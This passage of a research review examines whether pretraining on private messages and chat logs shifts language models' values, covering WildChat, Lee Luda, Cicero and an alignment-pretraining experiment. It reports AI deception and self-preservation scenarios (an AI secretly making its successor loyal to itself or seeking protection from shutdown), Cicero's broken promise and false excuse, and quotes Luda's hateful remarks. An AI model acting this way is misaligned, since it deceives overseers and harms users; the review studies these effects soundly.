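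Jailbreaking a chatbot is also an odd sort of manipulation, unlike exploiting a friend's guilt or a colleague's fear of losing her job. None of these studies counts guilt trips, flattery or emotional threats aimed at the chatbot, though those would be closer to how people manipulate each other.

LMSYS-Chat-1M overstates such pressure because people visited the site to test models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset's chats as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models, and reports that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. A visitor who opens with a request for bomb instructions may only want to see which model refuses.

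What a model learns from the replies depends heavily on which model wrote them. Zheng and colleagues found that the moderation tool flagged the user's message in 15,925 conversations with Vicuna-13B, which had no safety training, and the model's reply in 13,463. For Llama-2-13B-chat, which had safety training, the counts were 831 and 53. The two models' users may have made different requests, but the difference is too large for that to be the whole explanation. A model trained on Vicuna's replies to these messages would mostly learn to comply, and one trained on Llama's would mostly learn to refuse. Replies can also differ by date. In WildChat, the rate of toxic replies dropped sharply after OpenAI updated its models in late June 2023.

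Diplomacy is the only one of these datasets in which the writers labeled their own lies, which made up about 5% of messages. That is surprisingly low for a game that rewards betrayal, but a player who plans to attack an ally needs to be believed until then, and telling the truth helps. The figure can't be compared with those from the lie diaries, which counted lies per conversation. It does suggest that a corpus can contain a lot of manipulation even when nearly every sentence in it is true.

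### Who is missing, and how private a chatbot feels

WildChat's users differ from ordinary chatbot users, and collecting more WildChat conversations wouldn't correct this. Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among the least active users of each service, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot's, while programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%. Questions about homes and cars were less common in WildChat, at 1.2% compared with 4.9%, as were those about travel, at 0.6% compared with 3.2%. WildChat users as a whole most resembled Copilot's most active users.

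Part of the explanation is where WildChat's users came from. The service was hosted on Hugging Face, which attracts programmers, and users shared the link on Reddit. It also needed no account, so it suited people who wanted to do things that might get them banned by OpenAI, as Mireshghallah and colleagues point out. A company's own logs probably contain less of this forbidden material. They may contain more ordinary confessions, apart from those made in temporary chats, because the company's users haven't just agreed to have their conversations published.

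Whether people confide in a chatbot can depend on whom they want to keep information from. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people online, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for health and relationship advice. Some found a chatbot more private than a person because it wouldn't judge or mock them. One had asked a chatbot about sexual orientation while still in the closet. Others worried about what companies or governments would do with the data, and a transgender participant wrote, "i try not to leave a record". The survey is too small and specialised to show how common either view is.

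Both groups want to avoid exposure, but they fear different people or institutions. For someone who fears their family, a chatbot is the most private outlet available, and the log may contain things that appear in no email or text message. Someone who fears the chatbot company or the state will avoid chatbots or tell them little. So chat logs can be more candid than messages between people on some subjects, but they leave out many of the people with the most to hide.

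### Which corpus can stand in for private speech

The Enron email dataset is the best stand-in for private conversation between people at work, and therefore for the archives that developers are now buying. The emails involve real bosses, favours and pressure, and their writers didn't know that strangers would read them. However, they cover only one company's managers, about 25 years ago. The Pile, a widely used open pretraining collection from 2020, includes the emails, so many base models have already been trained on them. Training those models on the emails again may change them less than training on a new archive would.

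None of the six datasets is an adequate substitute for talk between couples, relatives or close friends. The KakaoTalk messages that a South Korean company used to build a chatbot are much closer to that kind of talk, but researchers can't simply download them.

The Diplomacy messages suit a narrower purpose, testing whether a model becomes less honest when it learns from text written to deceive. The same players wrote truthful and false messages about the same armies and borders, so a researcher can compare the two with little difference in topic or style. The dataset contains fewer than a thousand lies, which is enough for a small fine-tuning experiment but far too few for pretraining.

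WildChat is the best public substitute for a company's chat logs if the researcher removes templates, limits the number of chats from each user and separates the fiction. Its user turns show how people ask a chatbot for help and what they tell it. Its replies are useful for studying what a new model inherits from an older chatbot, which is a different question from what it learns from private speech. LMSYS-Chat-1M is better for studying how different models answer users who are testing them.

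ShareGPT and OpenAssistant are poor substitutes for private speech because people chose or wrote the conversations for others to read, but this also makes them useful for comparison. ShareGPT and the early part of WildChat both record people talking to ChatGPT in 2023, but ShareGPT contains only chats that users were willing to share. If a researcher matched the two datasets for language, topic and ChatGPT version, any remaining difference between models trained on them would be a rough measure of what people leave out when they choose which conversations to share.

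## Changing the pretraining mix

A developer who adds emails or chat logs to pretraining mixes them with hundreds of billions of tokens of other text, and often trillions, so they make up a small share of the data. The best experiment on small shares of pretraining data found that they can have a large effect, although it didn't test conversation.

### One percent of documents about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AIs behaving badly. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small compared with commercial chatbots. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text in a stage called midtraining. The models differed in the text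 about AI that they were trained on.

One model trained on unfiltered web text. For another, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed sinister machines such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the total, and replaced them with more of the remaining text. The other two trained on the unfiltered text plus 5 billion tokens of documents that language models had written for the experiment, about 1% of the mix. In the negative documents, an AI faces a tempting choice and does the wrong thing, such as deceiving its developers. In the positive ones, an AI in a similar situation does the right thing, and the document explains why it rejected the alternative.

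The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either build in the goals its developers specified or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The misaligned action always offered something useful to an AI with plans of its own, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. There were 4,174 scenarios, on topics including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 that came from articles and podcasts about AI safety. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which came from textbook chapters, to test whether what the models learned carried over to scenarios that weren't in the documents.

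| What the base model read | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Unfiltered text plus negative documents | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with AI content filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered text plus positive documents | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios that no document had covered. Filtering helped less, even though it changed about nine times as much of the text. The negative documents did little. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, both close to the 50% expected from random choice, and didn't change the rate on the held-out scenarios. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, so part of the six-point increase may be due to chance. A plausible reason the positive documents had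 more effect than the negative ones is that the web already has many stories about treacherous machines and rather few about machines that turn down power.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of SFT on 2.15 million conversations and preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs of replies. The benefit of the positive documents remained after post-training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the positive documents.

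Surprisingly, the model trained on negative documents now did better than the unfiltered one, with or without the instruction. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to a lot of bad behaviour early in training may be easier to train out of it. That can't be a general rule, because some models given negative documents later in training stayed worse after post-training.

The timing of the positive documents made a small difference. In one version, the researchers added them only in a final stage of a billion tokens, half of it synthetic, and used about a tenth as many as when they included them throughout. After post-training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on positive documents throughout.

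None of this is evidence about private conversation, because Tice and colleagues varied what their models read about AI but not the register or audience. Both sets of documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters and fiction, all of which are written for strangers.

The 1% figure also understates how much training the model got on each situation. It is a mixture proportion, the share of the training data that comes from one source or expresses one opinion, and that share covered a narrow set of situations. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every scenario. An airline's messages would spread the same number of tokens over gate changes, sick leave, lunch and divorce. Someone in the archive surely asks a colleague to lie to cover for them, but the archive wouldn't contain thousands of nearly identical requests with the same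 outcome.

Chat logs are closer to these documents than emails are, because every log shows an AI dealing with a person. A base model that reads many conversations in which ChatGPT declines to forge an alibi may come to expect that of AI assistants, as it apparently did from the positive documents. For an office archive to have a similar effect, the model would have to carry the habits of supervisors and sales staff over to a character it knows as an AI assistant, and Tice and colleagues' results give no reason to assume it would.

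### News, forums and state media

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) varied the source of the text in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They further pretrained RoBERTa and GPT-2, two language models from 2019, on six collections of similar size. Three were news from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and three were Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political communities. They then scored the models on the political compass test, which turns agreement with 62 statements into a social and an economic position, each between −10 and 10. RoBERTa fills in blanks and can't write an answer, so they had it supply the missing word in "I ___ with this statement."

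Training on Reddit text moved RoBERTa's position on social questions by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news. On economic questions, news moved it more, by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. The biggest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which took the model from 2.97 on the conservative side of the social scale to 3.03 on the liberal side. Most other shifts were small, and training on more text for longer didn't push the model to either extreme.

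This experiment is useful for testing the hypothesis because it compares journalists' articles with ordinary people's conversations. Both are public, though, and the difference probably isn't due to candour. Feng and colleagues suspect that it reflects subject matter, since political argument on social media is mostly about social issues and newspapers cover the economy more. They also used a classifier to remove hateful posts from the data, so the models weren't trained on some of the frankest material.

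RoBERTa and GPT-2 are very old models that nobody would use as assistants now. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined three more recent open models and their training data. The researchers had language models label samples of the training documents for their stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, then compared those stances with the three models' answers to statements on the same issues. The stances matched the answers closely, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The base models already leaned the same way as their later versions, although the data for SFT and preference optimisation was more lopsided than any of the pretraining data.

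Only about 5% of the pretraining documents had a political leaning. If the models got their politics from those documents, a small part of the mix can determine a model's opinion on a subject, as long as the rest doesn't address it. This is consistent with Tice and colleagues' experiment, which used a concentrated dose.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues say it doesn't show what would happen if somebody changed the data. The four pretraining collections also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model's opinions would match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as the one it was. This similarity suggests that different methods of filtering the public web leave its politics much the same. Private messages would differ from the usual mix much more than newly filtered web text would.

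The best source for a causal test with recent models is *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, in which Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found Chinese state-coordinated media in open training collections and then ran pretraining experiments with it. According to a summary in the lead author's speaker profile, *Hannah Waight* (Cascadia R Conf), additional pretraining on this material made an open model answer more positively about China's political institutions and leaders. Commercial models also answered more positively about them in Chinese than in English.

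So the source of pretraining text can change what a model endorses, at least on subjects that the source treats one-sidedly. State media presents a consistent view of the Chinese leadership, but it is much harder to say what view, if any, would dominate millions of private messages. Where people disagree as much in private as in public, training on their messages may not shift the model's values.

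### Abusive posts and spoken language

Public text may make models nice because its writers are protecting their reputations. One way to test this is to train on anonymous text, where writers have no reputation to protect, such as posts on 4chan, a public forum notorious for abuse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of 4chan. The forum's share rose from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and the totals ranged from about 20 to 26 billion tokens. The researchers trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

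They then gave the models the openings of passages, many of them hostile to some group of people, and used software to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The models trained on 4chan were more toxic than the others before treatment, but less toxic after any of the usual treatments. Li and colleagues think that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it as a distinct concept, which later training can then suppress without disturbing much else. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity distinguished toxic from harmless text more accurately in the model trained on 4chan. The benefit peaked when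 4chan made up about 10% of the training data. Above that, toxicity after most of the treatments gradually rose again.

Tice and colleagues cite this work to explain why their negative documents unexpectedly helped. A base model therefore can't be judged as if it were the finished product, because frank or ugly text in pretraining may make the base model worse but the assistant trained from it better.

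Li and colleagues measured toxicity and skill, so their results don't establish that 4chan changed the models' values. Toxicity depends partly on wording, so software that detects offensive language would pass a polite note explaining how to blackmail a colleague, and might flag a kind note that contains obscenities. 4chan is also an odd proxy for private candour, because its users have an audience and many of them are trying to shock it.

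Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, come closest to isolating the effect of register. They used a classifier to sort web text by register and trained models of 1.71 billion parameters, each on up to 100 billion tokens from a single register. The registers included news, opinion, instructions, forum discussion and spoken language such as interviews and speeches. All the text came from the open web, so even the spoken language had a public audience.

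The researchers measured only the models' skill. Models trained on forum discussion or spoken language did worse on average, over nine standard tests, than those trained on descriptions, instructions or opinion. The model trained on news also did worse, scoring close to the bottom. Adding forum discussion and spoken language to mixtures lowered the scores, but it also left less room for the registers that helped most, so the conversation itself may not have caused the drop.

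One of the nine tests covers social situations, and the models trained on opinion and narrative did well on it. But it measures whether a model knows how people feel and what they will probably do next, which a manipulator needs to know as much as a friend does. Myntti and colleagues therefore give a practical warning about replacing informative prose with chat, but they don't provide evidence about what a model trained on chat would recommend. Putting moral questions to the models they have already trained would provide some evidence with little extra work.

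### Whether assistants keep the norms of the text they read

Finished assistants provide a different kind of check on whether a model keeps the norms of its pretraining text. If it does, an assistant pretrained on the public web should give roughly the kind of advice found there.

van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, tested this with 11,565 posts from a Reddit community for relationship advice. Four inexpensive models, from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, answered each post, and van Nuenen compared their answers with the highest-voted substantial comment by a person. On a measure of how far the wording leaned towards leaving the partner, the human comments scored 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40.

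In one post, a woman's husband monitors her phone and has started timing her trips to the grocery store. The top comment identifies this as controlling behaviour and tells her to start making an exit plan. The answer from OpenAI's model differs in substance as well as style, suggesting an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

Uncertainty about the facts doesn't seem to explain the models' caution. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments leaned towards leaving, the top comments scored 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57, so the gap was wider where the humans were surer. The gap also persisted on 891 posts where all four models had classified the situation as harmful.

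These commenters aren't a reliable standard for good advice. Voting rewards certainty, and strangers who urge a divorce don't have to live with the consequences. The scores also come from counts of words and phrases, though two people who compared a sample of the answers nearly always agreed with the scores' direction. Still, the result fits poorly with the hypothesis, because the public text here is blunter than the assistants' answers. The assistants didn't copy their soothing tone from this part of the public web, and a developer who wants franker advice may not need private messages to get it.

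The models do seem capable of this frankness. When van Nuenen told them to answer as a commenter in that community would, the gap in recommending an exit shrank by 38%. DeepSeek's model produced "DUMP HER", while OpenAI's kept hedging. This suggests that at least some of the models learned the community's norms in pretraining and that later training taught them a different default. The study can't confirm this, because the companies don't publish their training data and van Nuenen had no base models to compare.

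The way assistants express obligation points towards pretraining instead. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "should", "must" and "have to" in human and AI writing. In answers to personal questions and moral dilemmas, people used them about 48 to 51 times per 10,000 words, while eleven models from seven organisations used them 13 to 33.5 times. Much of the shortfall was in the forms people use to press somebody. In two large collections of factual writing and questions and answers, people wrote "have to" three times as often as the models and "can't" five times as often, while the models wrote slightly more "must", "need to" and "cannot".

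That is roughly how books and manuals read, and the models' overall rates fall within the range of a century of published American prose. Hart and colleagues argue that the models picked up the register of the formal text they learned from. Models from independent companies share the habit, which supports this explanation only somewhat, because the companies also all prefer measured, inoffensive assistants. Hart and colleagues also tested a more specific prediction, that models should underuse expressions that have become rarer in books and keep up with those that have become more common. It held weakly for negative forms like "can't" and failed for positive ones. They leave open how much of the gap comes from pretraining and how much from later training. Running the same count on base models would help to separate the two.

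The evidence is mixed. Assistants write somewhat like formal public text, but their verdicts differ from those of an informal public forum where people give the same sort of advice. Adding private conversation to pretraining might therefore make an assistant write "you have to" more often without making it more likely to tell someone to leave.

### How much of the mix WildChat could fill

Repeating Tice and colleagues' experiment with real conversation as the 1% would take 5 billion tokens of conversation. The obvious source is WildChat, whose first full release contains 1,039,785 conversations, 478,498 of them in English, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026).

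Users contributed roughly 0.8 billion tokens to that release, about 40% of the text, so the whole of it comes to about 2 billion tokens, or 1,900 per conversation. If English conversations are of average length, they supply

$$478{,}498 \times 1{,}900 \approx 0.9 \text{ billion tokens.}$$

The average length is the uncertain part of this calculation. *ShareChat* (2025) gives a longer average for WildChat's replies, about 520 tokens. Zhao and colleagues counted 2.52 exchanges per conversation, which makes about 1,310 tokens of replies. If replies are 60% of the text, a conversation has about 2,200 tokens and the English total is just over 1 billion. Using English's share of exchanges (53%) instead of its share of conversations (46%) also gives a total of about 1.1 billion. One billion is therefore a close enough estimate. It is a fifth of what the experiment needs, or 0.2% of 500 billion.

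Repeating the text would make up some of the shortfall. Myntti and colleagues cite evidence that training on the same text up to four times loses almost nothing, but WildChat would need about five passes. The later WildChat release has 4.8 million conversations according to *Search Arena* (2025), or about 9 billion tokens at 1,900 per conversation. Removing the 39% of conversations that come from templates leaves between 5 and 6 billion tokens. If about half of those are in English, the researcher still doesn't have enough.

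The shortage is worse for anyone interested in what people write rather than ChatGPT's replies. After near-duplicates are removed, the English part of the first release has 384,336 conversations and about 0.7 billion tokens. Users wrote or pasted in only about 0.3 billion of those tokens.

Adding conversations late in training is more realistic. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from half a billion tokens at the end of training. WildChat's English conversations contain at least that many, even with duplicates removed, as long as the chatbot's replies are kept. Fine-tuning needs less data still, and *Value Drifts* (2025) used WildChat's English conversations there to study changes in models' values. To make conversations between people 1% of the pretraining mix, a researcher would need something like the Spirit Airlines archive, which at a guess holds 45 billion tokens, nine times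 the amount required.

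## Models trained to imitate people in private conversation

By 2020 the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab had an archive about as large as Spirit's, made up mostly of text messages between couples. It used them to build Lee Luda, a chatbot that was making hateful remarks about minorities within weeks of its launch. *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (Oh, 2025) links the hate speech to the use of private conversations for training. If that is right, Luda is the clearest real example of private text giving a model bad values, but the way the chatbot produced its replies makes this much less certain.

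### The KakaoTalk archive

Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which looked for signs of affection in conversations that users submitted from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that the country's data protection regulator found Scatter Lab had trained its chatbot Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users.

That is nearly 19 times the number of Teams messages in the Spirit archive, but KakaoTalk messages are very short. Yoon (2023), in *이루다 Overview*, a technical survey of the chatbot, reports that its 2020 training data was 400 gigabytes and that a 50-gigabyte collection from 2019 contained 6.5 billion tokens. At the same ratio, the 2020 data would have held about 52 billion tokens, or five or six per message.

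In the sample that Yoon prints, one person says they are starving, the other suggests eating later, and they settle on spicy rice cakes. Other messages were more intimate. In *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, Jo lists processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent as one of the violations. The apps had also collected data from children under 14.

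The users had accepted terms that mentioned "new service development", which the regulator ruled was too vague to count as consent to a chatbot. The people they were texting hadn't accepted those terms unless they also used the apps. This archive therefore fits the strict definition of private conversation better than WildChat does.

Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, launched on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Users soon posted screenshots of its remarks. When asked about lesbians, it answered, "I really hate them, they look disgusting, and it's creepy", according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021). It also called Black people creepy and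 sent one user somebody else's home address.

Scatter Lab suspended the service on January 11 or 12, 2021 (reports differ). In April the regulator imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations of privacy law. A Seoul court awarded users up to 400,000 won each in 2025. That ruling was under appeal when Hogan Lovells summarised it in *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The regulator and the court dealt with consent and personal data and did not determine why Luda was hateful.

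### How Luda chose a reply

Luda didn't write its replies. The regulator found that Scatter Lab had stored about 100 million KakaoTalk messages from women in their twenties and programmed the chatbot to select one of them each time. Yoon describes the method, which worked in two steps. The software first turned the recent conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used this to find stored messages that might suit it. A second model then scored the candidates, and Luda sent the winner. In symbols, the reply was

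$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r \in R} s(c, r)$$

where $c$ is the recent conversation, $R$ is the set of candidates and $s$ is the score for how well a message fits. The 9.4 billion messages went into training the models that did the matching. These belonged to the same family as RoBERTa and couldn't write replies themselves. Scatter Lab also tuned the scoring with examples that people had labelled for whether a reply was sensible and specific.

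A message written about one subject can be a fluent reply to a question about another. The woman who first typed that something looked disgusting and creepy could have been texting a friend about cockroaches, and her message would still have fit as an answer to "What do you think of lesbians?" The published remarks give this explanation some support. Buaeri reports in *"Les Dislike" "Black People Are Gross" AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy* that Luda used much the same words for lesbians, Black people and the subway seats reserved for pregnant women, which looks more like a stock expression of disgust than three separate opinions.

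Prejudice in the archive could still have affected the choice. If Koreans in their twenties often responded to mentions of lesbians with disgust, the scoring model would have learned to rate disgust as a fitting reply. Asking Luda the same question about straight people, or about kittens, would have helped to separate the explanations. If it had expressed disgust at them too, its remark about lesbians would be weak evidence of prejudice. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and it is probably too late to run one because Scatter Lab announced that it would destroy the message store and the model, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

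Translation adds another difficulty. In *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* (Moon Hee-chul, 2021), a user asks Luda what it would do if it were disabled, and Luda answers, "I'd rather die." In Buaeri's version, the question is what happens if someone is disabled, and Luda answers that they have no choice but to die. These are probably translations of the same exchange, since Korean often leaves out the subject of a sentence. Luda expresses a fear of becoming disabled in the first version and passes judgement on disabled people in the second.

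A system that only retrieves sentences can still have values. If Luda had reliably picked hostile answers about minorities and friendly ones about everybody else, it would have been a bigoted chatbot, even though it didn't write the sentences. But a few screenshots aren't enough to show that it did this. Deleting the hostile messages from the store would also have stopped Luda from sending them, but it wouldn't reliably stop a model that composes its own text from writing similar ones. Luda is therefore poor evidence about what modern chatbots would learn from the same archive.

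### Whether users goaded it

The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) gave a different explanation, that users had trained Luda to produce hate speech. This had happened in 2016 to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that lasted 16 hours. But Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said that Luda did not immediately learn from its conversations. If so, users had little chance to retrain it in three weeks. They could still steer its replies, because the scoring took account of what they had just said. Agreeing is an easy way to fit a leading question, and when one user asked whether Luda meant that women's rights weren't important, it replied, "I personally think so."

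Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence on goading in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*. They collected 639 screenshots of chats with Luda that people posted to a Korean forum in the first eight days of January 2021, and labelled what each user was trying to do.

| Apparent purpose of the user | Share of posted chats |
|---|---|
| No test | 49% |
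| Testing the technology, for example with typos | 18% |
| Testing its views on social issues | 11% |
| Seducing or "taming" it | 10% |
| Testing its response to hate speech or sexual harassment | 8% |
| Extracting private information | 3% |

About a fifth of the posts were therefore attempts to get Luda to give an opinion on a social issue or respond to abuse. Users often goaded Luda, but in some chats it raised a controversial subject first, with a user who wasn't testing it and who then posted in astonishment. Cho and colleagues don't say how many such chats there were. They also looked at only one forum, where people post whatever is most striking, and they stopped collecting posts before an influx of trolls. The annotators had to guess at motives to label the posts, and they agreed only moderately (0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement).

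Goading can explain why a user received a hostile message at a particular moment, but not how the message got into the store. Unless a screenshot was fake, a woman in her twenties had probably typed the words to someone she trusted. Some screenshots may well have been fake. In *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (채, 2021), Kim says that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or had parts obscured, though he seems to mean the ones that exposed personal details.

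The scandal also doesn't establish how often Luda was hateful. Moon Hee-chul reported 70 million chats by the time of the controversy. If one in 100,000 contained a hateful reply, that would be 700 chats, enough to cause a national scandal. Scatter Lab had compiled its list of banned words from a pilot with about 2,000 people, but 820,000 eventually talked to Luda. The filter's failures are evidence that the archive contained some ugly messages, but not that private messages are uglier than Korean forum posts. The same retrieval system might well have done worse with a store of forum posts.

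Scatter Lab's second version, Luda 2.0, is closer to the kind of chatbot needed to test the hypothesis. It used a model with 2.3 billion parameters that writes its own replies, and Kim told 채 that the company was asking app users for consent again and having three people check data for discrimination. Comparing its moral judgements with those of a similar Korean model trained on news would be very informative. Yoon describes a roughly similar comparison for the first Luda's matching model. Pretraining on dialogue alone gave the best results, better than also including text such as Wikipedia, but the tests covered skills such as matching replies to messages, not values.

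### Negotiators and Diplomacy players

Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, have twice trained models on private bargaining and had them write their own messages. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between pairs of paid workers. Each pair had to divide some books, hats and balls, and each worker knew only what the items were worth to themselves. They first trained a model to imitate the workers' messages, then had it practise against a copy of the imitator and rewarded it for the points it won.

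The model that only imitated people negotiated fluently but was too willing to compromise. After the practice, the researchers saw agents feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so they could later concede it. Nobody had programmed this tactic. The agents may have learned it from the workers, who had the same reason to use it, and the reward may then have reinforced it. The researchers gave examples of the tactic but didn't report how often each version of the model used it, so the study can't show how much came from imitation and how much from the reward. The workers also knew they were producing data for somebody, so the text is less private than it looks.

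Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy player, was trained on more natural conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy*, fine-tuned a language model on 12.9 million messages that people had sent each other in 40,408 online games. Many of those people were lying, so a model that simply imitated them would sometimes make false promises.

To prevent this, the researchers tied Cicero's messages to its plans. They used software to label each human message with the moves it implied, and trained the model to write messages that matched a given set of moves. During a game, a separate planning program chose Cicero's moves and the moves Cicero should try to get from the other player. The language model wrote a message to match, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical or would hurt Cicero's position. So when Cicero told an ally where its army was going, the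 message was supposed to describe its actual plan. The researchers accepted that this would sometimes reveal Cicero's plans to an enemy.

The arrangement didn't make Cicero reliably honest. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI deception*, went through its published games and found one in which it played France and agreed with Germany to move against England. It then promised to defend England if anyone entered the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed the promise. A rule that ties each message to the current plan prevents some lies, but Cicero could still make a promise that matched its plan, recalculate on the next turn and break it, because the planning program wasn't bound by earlier promises.

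Another example has more to do with imitation. After a fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The answer gained it nothing in the game. Players in the archive presumably made such excuses frequently, and often truthfully, and a model that reproduces their small talk will state falsehoods about itself without any motive to deceive. Developers who train on private messages should expect this kind of falsehood even if every message in the archive is true.

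However, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and people and found that it won through strategy and was weak at deception and persuasion. Neither group of critics had a version of Cicero trained on the same messages without the link to its plans, or one trained on messages from a game that doesn't reward lying. Their work therefore can't show how much of Cicero's betrayal came from the private text and how much from the planning program, which chose moves to win a game that rewards betrayal. The planning program seems the more likely source of the attack on England.

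### Models of chatbot users

Several groups have recently trained models on the human side of WildChat to simulate users when testing or training assistants. Naous and colleagues trained Llama 3 base models to write the user's next message, given the chat so far and a short summary of what the user wanted. They used 343,951 conversations and kept each person's chats together, so the test conversations came from people the model hadn't seen. They compared their larger model, UserLM-8b, with assistants instructed to act like users.

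| Measure | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o acting as a user | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 95% | 74% | 94% |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 80% | 3% | 90% |
| Accuracy in ending the chat when the user did (0 to 100) | 64 | 1 | Not applicable |
| Stays in the user's role when asked for the answer | 94% | 39% | Not measured |
| Sticks to the request when offered something else | 95% | 71% | Not measured |

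UserLM-8b was far better at sounding and behaving like a user. It gave out information gradually, repeated itself and added demands, which made the assistant's task harder. As the assistant, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of maths and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

Most of these differences concern register and the habits of a role. The last row comes closest to measuring a value, because it resembles a test of sycophancy. In one example, the user asks who sang "I'm a Nut", and the assistant says it isn't sure and suggests exploring unusual musical instruments instead. UserLM-8b nearly always kept to its question, whereas GPT-4o accepted the diversion more often. Naous and colleagues suspect that assistants accept it because they are sycophantic. That may be part of the explanation, but GPT-4o-mini, a smaller assistant, kept to the question 89%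 of the time. Persistence in getting what a user wants from a conversation is also a different trait from willingness to tell someone that their business plan is bad.

The researchers also tried starting from a finished assistant instead of a base model when training on user messages, and the results were worse. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On conversations from a different dataset, the larger model scored 7.4 when it started from the base version and 27.3 when it started from the assistant. Some effect of the assistant training remained after more than a million examples of people's own writing. It could be only the polished style, but the result is a warning for developers who hope to make a finished assistant more candid by training it on users' messages.

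The paper doesn't test UserLM-8b's values. According to its ethics statement, the model is expected to behave like a base model, which may produce more toxic text than an assistant, but the paper doesn't measure this. Ordinary moral questionnaires would be awkward to use because the model has learned to ask for help, not to give it. The test with the offered diversion could be adapted instead. The model would play the man who forgot his sister's birthday, and the assistant would offer him an honest apology in place of the hospital story. How often the model insisted on the lie would be some evidence of the norms it learned. Comparing the result with that of an otherwise identical model trained on forum posts would come close to testing the hypothesis. UserLM-8b is public, so one of the two models is already available.

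*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up at Google, gives indirect evidence of how frank users are. Gemini was used to read WildChat conversations and write down what the user seemed to think of each reply. Of the 238,636 reactions it labelled, 14% were criticism, 1% were praise and the rest were neutral. Satisfied users often leave without commenting, so praise is probably rarer in the log than satisfaction was. Still, models trained on these messages will be trained on very little of the false praise that people in the lie diaries often gave their friends.

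The user models in the same study were trained to produce these private thoughts before each message. Gemini wrote the thoughts, so the models learned an assistant's guesses about what people think, along with people's actual words. The researchers also removed every conversation that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as toxic. This is sensible for building a simulator, but it discards some of the text most likely to change a model's values.

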